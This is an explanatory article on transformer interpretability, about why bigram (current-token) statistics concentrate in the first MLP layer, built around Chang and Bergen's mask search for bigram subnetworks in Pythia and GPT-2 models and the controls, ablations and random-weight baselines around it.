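# Why the first MLP layer of a transformer tends to hold token-level statistics

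## How a transformer gets from the current token to the next one

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A model's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which weights are responsible for which parts of the computation.

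A transformer can make some next-token predictions from the current token alone. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", whatever the rest of the sentence is about. Such regularities are token-level statistics. In the models that researchers have searched for the weights behind these statistics, more of those weights are in the first MLP, the feed-forward part of the first layer, than in any other single place. Nobody designed the models that way, and the reason is unsettled.

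### Predicting from the current token alone

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a bigram prediction is a next-token distribution that depends only on the current token. Making one does not take a neural network. Jurafsky and Martin estimate the probability that token $b$ follows token $a$ by counting pairs in a corpus:

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a\,b)}{\sum_{c} C(a\,c)}$$

$C(a\,b)$ is the number of times $b$ comes directly after $a$, and the sum runs over every token $c$ in the vocabulary. For example, the three-sentence corpus "the fish ate. the fish ate. the fish ate the fish." has a vocabulary of four tokens if the full stop counts as one. The table below is computed from its counts, and each row is the distribution of the next token after one current token.

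| Current token | the | fish | ate | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| fish | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| ate | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| . | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tables from real text are larger and mostly empty. In a corpus of 9,332 restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, most word pairs never occur, but "want" follows 827 of the 2,533 occurrences of "i", a probability of 0.33.

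Even in the toy corpus, bigram predictions leave out useful information from earlier positions. Within a sentence, the first "fish" is always followed by "ate" and the second by a full stop. A bigram table uses only the current token, so its row for "fish" combines the two cases, giving "ate" a probability of 0.75 and the full stop 0.25.

### One token's path through the model

Suppose a small transformer has the input "the fish ate the fish", and the current token is the second "fish". The model first looks up that token's row in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The row is a vector of $d$ numbers ($d$ was 512 in the original transformer). Both occurrences of "fish" get the same row. The original design then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position (Xiao and Zhu, 2023, *Introduction to Transformers*), so the two occurrences start with slightly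 different vectors.

This vector is the beginning of the residual stream, a name that comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position has its own stream. Each layer of the model has two sublayers, attention and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward network or FFN), and each sublayer reads from the stream and adds its output back. With layer normalisation left out for the moment, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write layer $l$ at position $i$ as two additions:

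$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

In these formulas, each sublayer only adds to the stream, so the embedding of "fish" still contributes to the sum at every depth unless a later sublayer cancels it by adding its negative. In principle, then, both the first and the last MLP have access to the current token's identity.

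Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. At position $i$ it computes a query $x_iW_Q$ and compares it, by dot product, with a key $x_jW_K$ from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns the comparisons into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head's output is then a weighted sum:

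$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_iW_Q \cdot x_jW_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. At the second "fish", a head could put most of its weight on "ate", two positions back, and copy a signal that the verb has already appeared into the current stream. That signal distinguishes the second "fish" from the first. A layer has several heads, and their outputs are added together.

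The MLP has no such access. It consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $g$ between them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

A common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP in a given layer uses the same two matrices at every position, and its calculation at one position never uses the vector at another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally states that, in models that normalise before each sublayer, the MLP processes positions independently and the residual stream is the only channel between components.

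Each neuron in an MLP has a column of $W_{\text{in}}$ and a row of $W_{\text{out}}$. The column responds to some pattern in the stream, and the MLP adds the row to the stream in proportion to that response. Ferrando and colleagues relate this to a key-value memory. A neuron whose column lines up with the embedding of "fish" will respond whenever "fish" is the current token, and its row can raise the score of "ate". A set of such neurons for "fish" would amount to that token's row of the bigram table. Real neurons are rarely this simple, but the example shows that an MLP's structure is suited to storing bigram statistics.

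In the standard arrangement, the first MLP comes after the first attention sublayer, so its input already mixes the current token's embedding with information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. Some models run the two sublayers in parallel on the same input, so their first MLP receives the embedding without that information. An MLP's hidden layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, which by Xiao and Zhu's parameter counts gives the MLP about $8d^2$ weights, compared with $4d^2$ for attention. The MLP therefore holds about two thirds of the weights in an ordinary layer.

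### Where layer normalisation goes

Adding outputs layer after layer can make the stream's numbers grow, so transformers rescale them. Layer normalisation takes a single vector $v$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{LN}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If every entry of $\gamma$ is 1 and every entry of $\beta$ is 0, the vector (2, 4, 6, 8) becomes roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). So does (20, 40, 60, 80), because the operation keeps the pattern of the entries but removes their overall scale.

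Designers have put it in two main places. If $F$ stands for a sublayer, either attention or MLP, the updates are:

$$\text{Post-LN:}\quad x \leftarrow \text{LN}(x + F(x))$$

$$\text{Pre-LN:}\quad x \leftarrow x + F(\text{LN}(x))$$

Post-LN normalises the stream after every addition. Pre-LN normalises only the copy that the sublayer reads and leaves the stream unchanged, so Pre-LN models need a final normalisation before they make a prediction. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) classes the original transformer and BERT, an early and widely used language model, as Post-LN. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) lists GPT-2 and GPT-3 among Pre-LN models, and Ferrando and colleagues say that modern models consistently normalise first.

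Where the normalisation is placed makes little difference to the first MLP's input, which is a normalised vector either way. The placement matters much more during training, because it affects the size of the gradients for each layer's weights.

### From the stream to a loss

After the last layer $L$, a Pre-LN model applies its final normalisation and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary entry. That produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

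$$p_i = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(x_i^{L})\,W_U\big)$$

The final residual stream is a sum, so each sublayer adds its own term to the scores, rescaled by the final normalisation. The first MLP's output can therefore affect the scores without being processed by later layers.

Elhage and colleagues considered a "zero-layer" transformer, which has only an embedding and an unembedding. It can't move information between positions, so the best it can do is approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. Every full-size transformer contains the same direct path from embedding to unembedding. A transformer could therefore store bigram statistics without using any layers, and it is not obvious in advance that any MLP should hold them.

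Training needs a measure of error. Next-token loss is the average, over positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(t_{i+1})$$

Here $t_{i+1}$ is the token that follows position $i$, and $n$ is the number of predictions. Each term of the sum, before averaging, is the surprisal of that token, which is higher for less likely tokens. In the toy table, "ate" after "fish" has a surprisal of 0.29 (with natural logarithms), and a full stop after "fish" has a surprisal of 1.39.

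The toy corpus has 13 next-token predictions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four tokens has a loss of 1.39. The bigram table lowers this to 0.32, and a model that can also tell the first "fish" in a sentence from the second gets to 0.15. The corpus is far more predictable than real text, so the sizes of these drops mean little, but a model can remove much of the loss using only the current token.

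The gradient tells the training procedure which way to move each weight. For a weight $w$ it is the derivative $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$, the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ changes. If it equals 0.02, raising $w$ by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.00002. Plain gradient descent takes a small step the other way, with a learning rate $\eta$ setting the length:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

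Under this rule, a weight with a larger gradient changes more in one step. A layer's gradient size is the norm of the gradients of all its weights, a single number for their overall magnitude. Training software computes gradients from the output backwards, so an early layer's gradients depend on every layer above it and on the normalisations along the way.

### The puzzle

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for small sets of weights that produce bigram predictions when all the other weights in the attention and MLP sublayers are zero. A "plurality" of those weights were in the first MLP, meaning more than in any other sublayer but not necessarily more than half. In a 12-layer model with the usual proportions, about 5.6% of randomly chosen weights would come from each MLP.

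The same concentration appears when Chang and Bergen run the search on a model at step zero of training, when its weights are still random. This is harder to explain, because random weights contain no information about which words follow which. Something in the architecture, or in the objective that guides the search, must already bias the search toward the first MLP. That bias doesn't necessarily explain why the concentration also appears there in a trained model.

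Three things may explain why the first MLP layer tends to hold token-level statistics. First, its input contains the current token's embedding and the output of at most one attention sublayer, so the current token is easier to read there than in any deeper layer. Second, bigram prediction substantially lowers next-token loss without any context, so the model should learn it early in training. Third, if the weights of early layers receive larger gradients, they may change sooner and more than the other weights, and whatever the model learns first may end up in them.

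Chang and Bergen suggest that the location of bigram weights may be inherent to the combination of the transformer architecture and next-token loss, "potentially due to larger gradients in earlier layers". For the gradients, they cite *NormFormer*, by Shleifer and colleagues, which reports that pattern in Pre-LN models. Chang and Bergen did not test this explanation or measure gradients, and *NormFormer* did not examine where a model stores its bigram statistics.

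## Finding the weights that make bigram predictions

In work presented at NeurIPS 2025, Chang and Bergen searched eight trained models for the weights that make bigram predictions. Four were from Pythia, a family of models released for research with checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). Three were GPT-2 models of different sizes, and the eighth was a retrained GPT-2 small with its own checkpoints. The largest of the eight, Pythia 1B, has about a billion parameters.

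Chang and Bergen wanted to find a part of a language model simple enough to understand completely, so that researchers could add other circuits to it and see what each one changes. Bigrams suit that purpose because a bigram model produces a prediction for every possible input. Pythia 160M has 84,934,656 weights to choose from, which gives too many subsets to try them all, so Chang and Bergen learned the subset by gradient descent.

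### Learning a mask

The method, continuous sparsification, comes from Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, who used it to shrink image classifiers and trained the weights and the mask together. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied it to models that had finished training and left their weights alone. Chang and Bergen did the same. They froze every weight $w_i$ and gave it one new number, a score $s_i$, which a sigmoid function converts to a mask value between 0 and 1:

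$$M_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa s_i}}$$

The masked model replaces each weight $w_i$ with $M_i w_i$. All the scores start at 0, so the search begins with every weight at half its original value.

$\kappa$ controls how sharp the sigmoid is. When $\kappa$ is 1, a score of 0.2 gives a mask value of 0.55 and a score of −0.2 gives 0.45. When $\kappa$ is 10, the same scores give 0.88 and 0.12, and at 100 they give practically 1 and 0. Chang and Bergen raised $\kappa$ by 0.1% per training step, which multiplies it by about 148 over 5,000 steps. The increase has to be gradual because a hard on/off switch has a derivative of zero on either side of the jump, so gradient descent couldn't adjust the scores.

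They stopped each search when the number of weights with mask values between 0.1 and 0.9 fell below 1% of the number with mask values above 0.9. This usually took 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Rounding the mask to zeros and ones then changed very little.

The scores move so as to reduce a loss with two terms. At a position where the current token is $a$, and the masked model gives token $b$ a probability of $q_M(b)$, the loss is:

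$$\text{Loss}(M) = -\sum_b P(b \mid a)\log q_M(b) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy with the bigram distribution $P$. It is lowest when the masked model outputs exactly $P$, so it penalises any use of context. After "fish" in the earlier toy corpus, a masked model that matches the bigram table (0.75 for "ate", 0.25 for a full stop) has a cross-entropy of 0.56. Another masked model might detect the first "fish" in a sentence and give "ate" a probability of 0.99 and the full stop 0.01. Its ordinary next-token loss at that position would be very low, but its cross-entropy with $P$ would be 1.16.

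The second term penalizes keeping weights. $\lVert M\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values, which equals the number of kept weights once the mask is binary, and $|M|$ is the total number of weights under the mask. Chang and Bergen tried eight values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000. At $\lambda = 100$, keeping another 1% of the weights adds 1 to the loss, so keeping them reduces the total loss only if they lower the cross-entropy by more than 1.

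Differentiating the loss shows what decides whether a single weight stays:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}}{\partial s_i} = \kappa M_i(1-M_i)\left[\,w_i\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial (M_i w_i)} + \frac{\lambda}{|M|}\right]$$

CE is the first term of the loss. Gradient descent raises the score only if the bracket is negative, meaning that turning the weight up lowers the cross-entropy by more than the penalty $\lambda/|M|$. Large weights and weights with large gradients can pass this threshold more easily. So if early layers receive larger gradients, the search could favour them regardless of what happened in the model's original training.

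The mask does not cover the embedding and unembedding matrices or the layer normalisation parameters, so these always stay in place. Chang and Bergen are therefore comparing the first MLP only with other MLP and attention sublayers when they report that it holds most of the bigram weights. They also tested whether the embeddings could produce bigram predictions alone, by setting every weight the mask covers to zero. The bigram correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the model's surprisals and those of a bigram model, was then 0.305 in Pythia 160M, 0.628 in Pythia 1B and 0.680 in the retrained GPT-2 small. The direct path from embedding to unembedding, which is all that a zero-layer transformer has, does not hold an accurate bigram table in these models.

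### How close the subnetworks come

The search found a subnetwork with a bigram correlation above 0.95 in each of the eight models. The table lists the highest subnetwork correlation for each model next to the full model's correlation.

| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
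| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

The full models correlate less because they also use context. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a subnetwork's probabilities match those of the bigram model. If the subnetwork's surprisals were all exactly twice the bigram model's, the correlation would still be 1. Chang and Bergen say that cross-entropies gave similar patterns, and that they preferred correlations because these are easier to compare between models.

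For at least three of the models, Chang and Bergen got the highest correlation from a subnetwork trained with $\lambda = 0$. This setting puts no penalty on keeping weights, and the search then usually keeps about half of them. The sparse subnetworks are better evidence. For five models, Chang and Bergen picked the sparsest subnetwork whose correlation was within 0.04 of that of the subnetwork trained without a penalty, and used it for most of their later analyses.

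| Model | Weights kept | Share of masked weights | Bigram correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7,238,986 | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 1,378,087 | 0.17% | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 924,639 | 1.1% | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 small | 904,866 | 1.1% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 727,556 | 0.10% | 0.946 |

The Pythia 1B subnetwork reaches 0.959 with one weight in every 584. GPT-2 large falls just short of 0.95 at this sparsity.

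As the search keeps more weights, the correlation rises and then levels off at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. That is more than half of the masked weights in Pythia 70M and about 1.2% of those in Pythia 1B. A fixed number makes sense if the subnetwork stores something like a bigram table, since the table doesn't grow with the model. But the number is only rough. Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of masked weights, yet the Pythia subnetwork is eight times as large at the same $\lambda$ and nearly the same correlation.

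These subnetworks generate text like a bigram model's. Given "This is a sentence that", the Pythia 1B subnetwork continued with "the most of the most popular in the first time", in which each pair of neighbouring words is plausible but the whole phrase is meaningless.

### Where the kept weights are

To see where the weights are and whether they move, Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and at 21 checkpoints of the retrained GPT-2 small. The first MLP held the largest share of the subnetwork at every checkpoint, including step zero, when the weights were random. In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, a random choice of weights would put about 4.2% in each MLP.

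Later in training, the subnetwork spreads to other layers and includes more attention weights. At the last checkpoint of Pythia 1B, 82.1% of it is in MLPs and 17.9% in attention. MLPs contain two thirds of the masked weights, so they are only somewhat overrepresented by then. The query and key matrices hold 6.3% of the subnetwork, and the value and output matrices hold 11.6%. A random choice of weights would put 16.7% in each pair.

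The subnetwork has few query and key weights because those matrices determine which earlier positions a head reads from, and a bigram prediction doesn't use earlier positions. Chang and Bergen offer two possible reasons why it does include value and output weights. These matrices may hold some bigram information, since other researchers have found attention weights that store facts about a subject. Or the subnetwork may need them to keep its activations consistent with the patterns that the rest of the model produces. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

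Chang and Bergen also fitted a curve at each checkpoint to estimate the correlation that a subnetwork of a given size could reach. In Pythia 1B, the estimates peak near step 4,000. The full model's own predictions also come close to bigram predictions early in training, but the subnetwork peaks more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions stop getting closer. In the two smaller models, the delay is more than 1,000 steps.

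A model's bigram weights can keep improving while its full predictions move away from the bigram table, because other weights start to bring in context. The mask switches those other weights off, leaving the bigram predictions. After the peak, a subnetwork of a given size slowly becomes less able to reproduce them. With 500,000 weights, it could reach an estimated 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model puts some of the same weights to additional uses, making the bigram information harder to extract with a small mask. This fits the later spread across layers. It also means that the concentration in the first MLP comes at least partly from early training, and that later training reduces it but doesn't remove it.

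### The turn in the first layer

Evidence that does not depend on the mask also points to the first layer. Chang and Bergen measured how far each layer's activations are from the current token's embedding and from the final activations, which the unembedding turns into a prediction.

Chang and Bergen recorded the residual stream after every layer for 128,000 tokens. For each layer they used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, to fit two matrices. One maps the layer's activations back to the input embeddings, and the other maps them forward to the final activations. They then computed each matrix's eigenvalues, which can be complex numbers $a \pm bi$. The size of an eigenvalue describes stretching and its angle describes rotation. For example, a matrix that doubles every vector in a plane and turns it by 30 degrees has the eigenvalues $1.73 \pm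 i$, whose angle is 30 degrees. They ignored the stretching, because a feature that points in the same direction carries the same information at any length, and summarized each matrix by its median angle.

In the full GPT-2 large, the median rotation back to the input goes from 0 degrees before the first layer to 56.2 degrees after it. The rotation still needed to reach the output falls from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, so about a third of the total rotation towards the output happens in the first of 36 layers.

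The bigram subnetworks rotate the activations in a similar way. In the Pythia 160M subnetwork, the first layer increases the rotation relative to the input from 0 to 47.0 degrees and reduces the rotation relative to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Chang and Bergen also built random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each block, and these rotate the activations much less. The effect is weaker in the Pythia 1B bigram subnetwork than in the others, but still stronger than in its random counterpart.

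The same break appears in comparisons of how activations vary within each layer. In the full models, the embeddings look different from the output of every layer. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this difference and some of the groupings among later layers. In the larger models, random subnetworks of the same size leave the activations almost unchanged from layer to layer.

Both measurements compare the residual stream before and after an entire layer, so on their own they support a claim about the first layer as a whole and do not separate its MLP from its attention. The mask narrows the claim to the MLP.

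### Removing the subnetwork

A subnetwork that can make bigram predictions in isolation might still be irrelevant to the full model. To test this, Chang and Bergen set only the bigram weights to zero and measured next-token loss on 1.2 million tokens of held-out web text. The loss rose sharply, whereas removing a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each block had almost no effect. The random subnetwork had the same proportion of its weights in the first MLP, so the number of weights removed from that layer can't explain the increase in loss.

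With its bigram subnetwork removed (0.10% of its masked weights), GPT-2 large responded to the same opening with a string of line breaks. With a random subnetwork removed instead, it wrote ordinary sentences about the "right to be forgotten".

Chang and Bergen also compared the bigram subnetworks with "optimal" ones, which they found by running the same mask search for the few weights that best preserved the full model's output. When they forced these subnetworks to be very sparse, the subnetworks' surprisals correlated more with bigram surprisals than with the full model's. Bigram prediction is evidently a good use of weights when a model can keep only a few.

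The two searches also found many of the same weights. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contains 0.93% of the masked weights but 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork. Some overlap is inevitable because both subnetworks are concentrated in the same blocks, but even after allowing for that, the overlap is 15.3 times what chance would give. In the other four models, it ranges from 3.8 times (Pythia 160M) to 12.7 times (GPT-2 large). Removing the bigram subnetwork hurt the models about as much as removing an optimal one, and sometimes more, although the optimal ones were slightly larger.

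The overlap is good evidence that the bigram weights are not arbitrary, but agreement between two independent methods would be stronger evidence. Both searches use the same masking procedure and starting scores, so any bias in the procedure would appear in both. Also, less than half of the bigram subnetwork is in the optimal subnetwork in every model except Pythia 160M, and in GPT-2 small only 14.3% is.

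### Whether other weights would do

Chang and Bergen call their subnetworks both sufficient and necessary. The correlations show that the subnetworks are sufficient, meaning that they produce bigram predictions when everything else is zero. The ablations show that they are necessary in the sense Chang and Bergen test, which is that the full model can't make reasonable next-token predictions without them. Neither result rules out other, redundant weights that could also make bigram predictions, as Chang and Bergen acknowledge. One way to check would be to remove the first subnetwork and run the search again on what is left.

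Redundancy is a serious possibility, because researchers have found it in other networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list every possible subnetwork. Even for exclusive or, a simple logical function of two inputs, they found many subnetworks that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) collects similar cases from larger models, including parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that all write the same answer during step-by-step reasoning.

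In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of 12 MLP neurons in small language models. The models had to answer two-step questions, and overwriting all 12 neurons with their values from the first step usually changed the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where this changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

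In Yavuz's other experiment, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from questions about other countries made no difference. The neurons were producing a nearly constant signal that later parts of the model depended on, so the 27% drop doesn't show that they hold knowledge about capitals.

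Chang and Bergen's ablation also sets a group of weights to zero and compares the result with zeroing a random group, so the same doubt applies. Some of the damage could come from losing a constant contribution that every later layer depends on, rather than from losing bigram statistics. A stricter control would preserve the average output of the removed weights and delete only the part that varies with the token. The doubt doesn't apply to the finding that the weights are sufficient for bigram predictions, because a constant signal could not produce a different prediction for each current token.

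A bigram mask only has to work when all the dropped weights are set to zero together. It could therefore drop two parts of a model that cancel each other out, making them look unimportant even though removing either one alone would change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a more demanding test. Its method splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces and learns which of them matter for each token. The output must then stay the same when any combination of the unimportant pieces is removed, fully or partly.

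Nobody has applied this test to bigram subnetworks, but the method's results for a four-layer model allow a partial comparison. The first layer had 3,709 pieces in use, more than any other layer, and only about 1.2% of them mattered at a typical position, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% in the later layers. We would expect this pattern if the first layer stored separate information about many tokens, since each piece would rarely be needed. But the last layer had nearly as many pieces (3,472), and the counts combine attention with the MLP.

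As of late 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated Chang and Bergen's search. The nearest follow-up, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), cites their work but studies how closely models' outputs follow n-grams during training, not which weights are responsible. A replication would need little equipment, since each search took four to twelve hours on one graphics card. Chang has also published the finished masks, for example in *bigram-subnetworks-pythia-160m*, as files that mark every weight with a 1 or a 0.

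### Whether the full model makes a bigram prediction inside

The subnetwork makes bigram predictions when the other weights are zero, but in the full model those weights are active. Chang and Bergen don't claim that a language model first makes a bigram prediction in its first layer and then corrects it using context. To show that the full model contains such a prediction, researchers would have to read it out of the residual stream after the first layer, and neither of the usual tools is suitable.

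The simpler tool, the logit lens, treats an intermediate activation as though it were the final one. It applies the model's last normalisation and the unembedding matrix straight away:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{l}) = \text{LN}(x^{l})\,W_U$$

This only works if the layer already represents its predictions in the form that the unembedding decodes. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The first layer of that model could therefore make a prediction that the lens misses.

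Belrose and Furman's group built the tuned lens to solve this problem. For each layer, it fits a linear transformation that brings the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction, and applies it before the unembedding. Chang and Bergen think this is too powerful for the purpose. They fitted a linear transformation directly to the input embeddings, before the first layer, and got bigram correlations of 0.936 in Pythia 1B and 0.921 in the retrained GPT-2 small, though only 0.615 in Pythia 160M. An embedding represents only the current token, so the fitted transformation produced most of the prediction. If the tuned lens shows a bigram prediction after the first layer, it is hard to know whether the model or the lens made it.

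In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) defend the use of the tuned lens in early layers. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. To check whether the lens was just biased towards common tokens, they trained another one in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. They also point out that the training procedure is the same for every layer, so such a bias should appear in late layers too, but it doesn't.

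These checks make it unlikely that the lens creates a preference for common tokens, but they don't test whether a linear transformation computes bigram statistics from the current token's embedding. A model that has barely started to use the current token could also guess a common token nearly every time.

Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their own method is open to the same complaint. A mask over Pythia 1B has 805 million adjustable entries, so the search might assemble bigram predictions from weights that had no such role in the model. They answer that removing the subnetworks hurts the model, that the subnetworks overlap with the pruned ones and reproduce the first layer's turn, and that the same search works less well on random weights.

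## What the same search finds in a model with random weights

Chang and Bergen's search worked less well on untrained models, but it still selected more weights from the first MLP than from any other sublayer. Random weights contain no bigram statistics, so those in the resulting subnetwork must come from the search itself.

The search fits the mask to the true bigram distribution, and the mask can hold a lot of information. For example, the sparse mask for the trained Pythia 1B keeps 1.4 million of 805 million weights, and specifying which ones takes nearly 15 million bits, or about 1.8 megabytes.

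So the pattern at step zero shows where in the architecture the search finds weights it can use, not that an untrained model encodes anything about language. The pattern is also a baseline for the trained models, because the search might favour the first MLP even if training had stored nothing there.

The ablation experiments on trained models don't solve this problem. They can't show that the first MLP matters more than another MLP, because the bigram subnetworks and the random ones used for comparison take the same number of weights from the first MLP.

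### Choosing weights as a form of training

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a mask can raise accuracy above chance without any change to the weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks, used the final weights to choose a mask, and applied it to the networks' original random weights. An untrained network classifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, which is chance. A mask that kept weights that were large after training and had not changed sign raised this to 80%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the masked networks reached 24%. Replacing every kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised the best results to 86% and 41%.

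Zhou and colleagues explain these results by arguing that masking is a form of training. Pruned networks had done better with the removed weights fixed at zero than at their initial values, so they suspected that the mask was mostly removing weights that training had been moving towards zero anyway. To test this, they set a removed weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise fixed it at its initial value. These networks did about as well as ordinary pruned networks when few weights were removed, and better when many were.

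In those experiments, the mask's information came from an earlier round of ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues then skipped that round and trained the mask itself, keeping the network's weights random. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues took the same approach in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). Their algorithm, edge-popup, leaves the random weights unchanged and learns one score per weight, as continuous sparsification does in Chang and Bergen's search. They proved that when the algorithm swaps one connection for another and the rest of the subnetwork stays the same, the loss on the current batch falls, provided that the loss is smooth enough. Zhong and Andreas write in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) that both groups found subnetworks of untrained networks that were about as accurate as the fully trained networks.

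Chang and Bergen's search is also a restricted kind of gradient descent. Each weight starts at half its original value, and the search moves it up to its full value or down to zero. Gradients reach the scores the same way they reach the weights in ordinary training, from a cross-entropy loss at the output back through the same layers. Chang and Bergen base their explanation on this similarity. If the architecture and the loss together direct learning towards the first MLP, they should do so whether a model is learning its weights or the search is learning a mask.

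### What the trained embeddings contribute

Chang and Bergen ran the search on models with partly random weights to find out how much of a bigram subnetwork depends on the layers. The table gives the bigram correlations for these models and for the embeddings and unembeddings without any layers.

| Model searched | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
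| Everything random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings and unembeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings and unembeddings, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings and unembeddings, one linear map between them | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

The search can reach 0.896 in a completely random Pythia 1B because even a random embedding matrix gives each token its own vector, so the layers can still distinguish one current token from another. But similar tokens aren't placed close together in a random matrix. In a trained model, tokens that tend to have the same successors probably have similar embeddings, so a single change to the mask can improve the predictions for many of them.

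When Chang and Bergen put trained embeddings and unembeddings into the random models, the correlations rose almost to the level of the fully trained models. In Pythia 160M the correlation was slightly higher (0.965 compared with 0.964). Only GPT-2 small had a noticeable gap. Chang and Bergen conclude that trained embeddings are much of the reason they can find accurate bigram subnetworks in trained models but not in random ones. Masking can therefore produce an accurate subnetwork from layers that hold no bigram statistics, so finding one in a trained model is not enough to show that its layers hold them.

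The input and output embeddings still need some transformation between them. A single linear map is nearly enough in two models, with correlations above 0.9, but in Pythia 160M it gives only 0.615, far below the 0.965 from a mask over random layers. Perhaps that model needs the nonlinear function in its MLPs. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Chang and Bergen fitted the linear map to reproduce the bigram subnetwork's final activations. A map fitted directly to the bigram probabilities might do better.

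Zhong and Andreas had found something similar without using masks. They froze the random layers of two-layer transformers and trained only the embeddings and unembeddings. With a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, these models solved all four test tasks perfectly, including ten-digit addition. With 16 dimensions, they got only 26.6% of the additions right. Zhong and Andreas attribute the wider models' success to what they call subspace selection, in which training moves the embeddings into a few directions of the residual stream where the random layers already happen to compute something useful.

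Zhong and Andreas's experiments also suggest that the embeddings matter more than the unembedding, at least for their four tasks, none of which was bigram prediction. When they trained only the embeddings, the models were still perfect on three of the tasks, but when they trained only the unembedding, the models were not close to perfect on any. Chang and Bergen's table can't separate the effects of the two matrices because they replaced both together.

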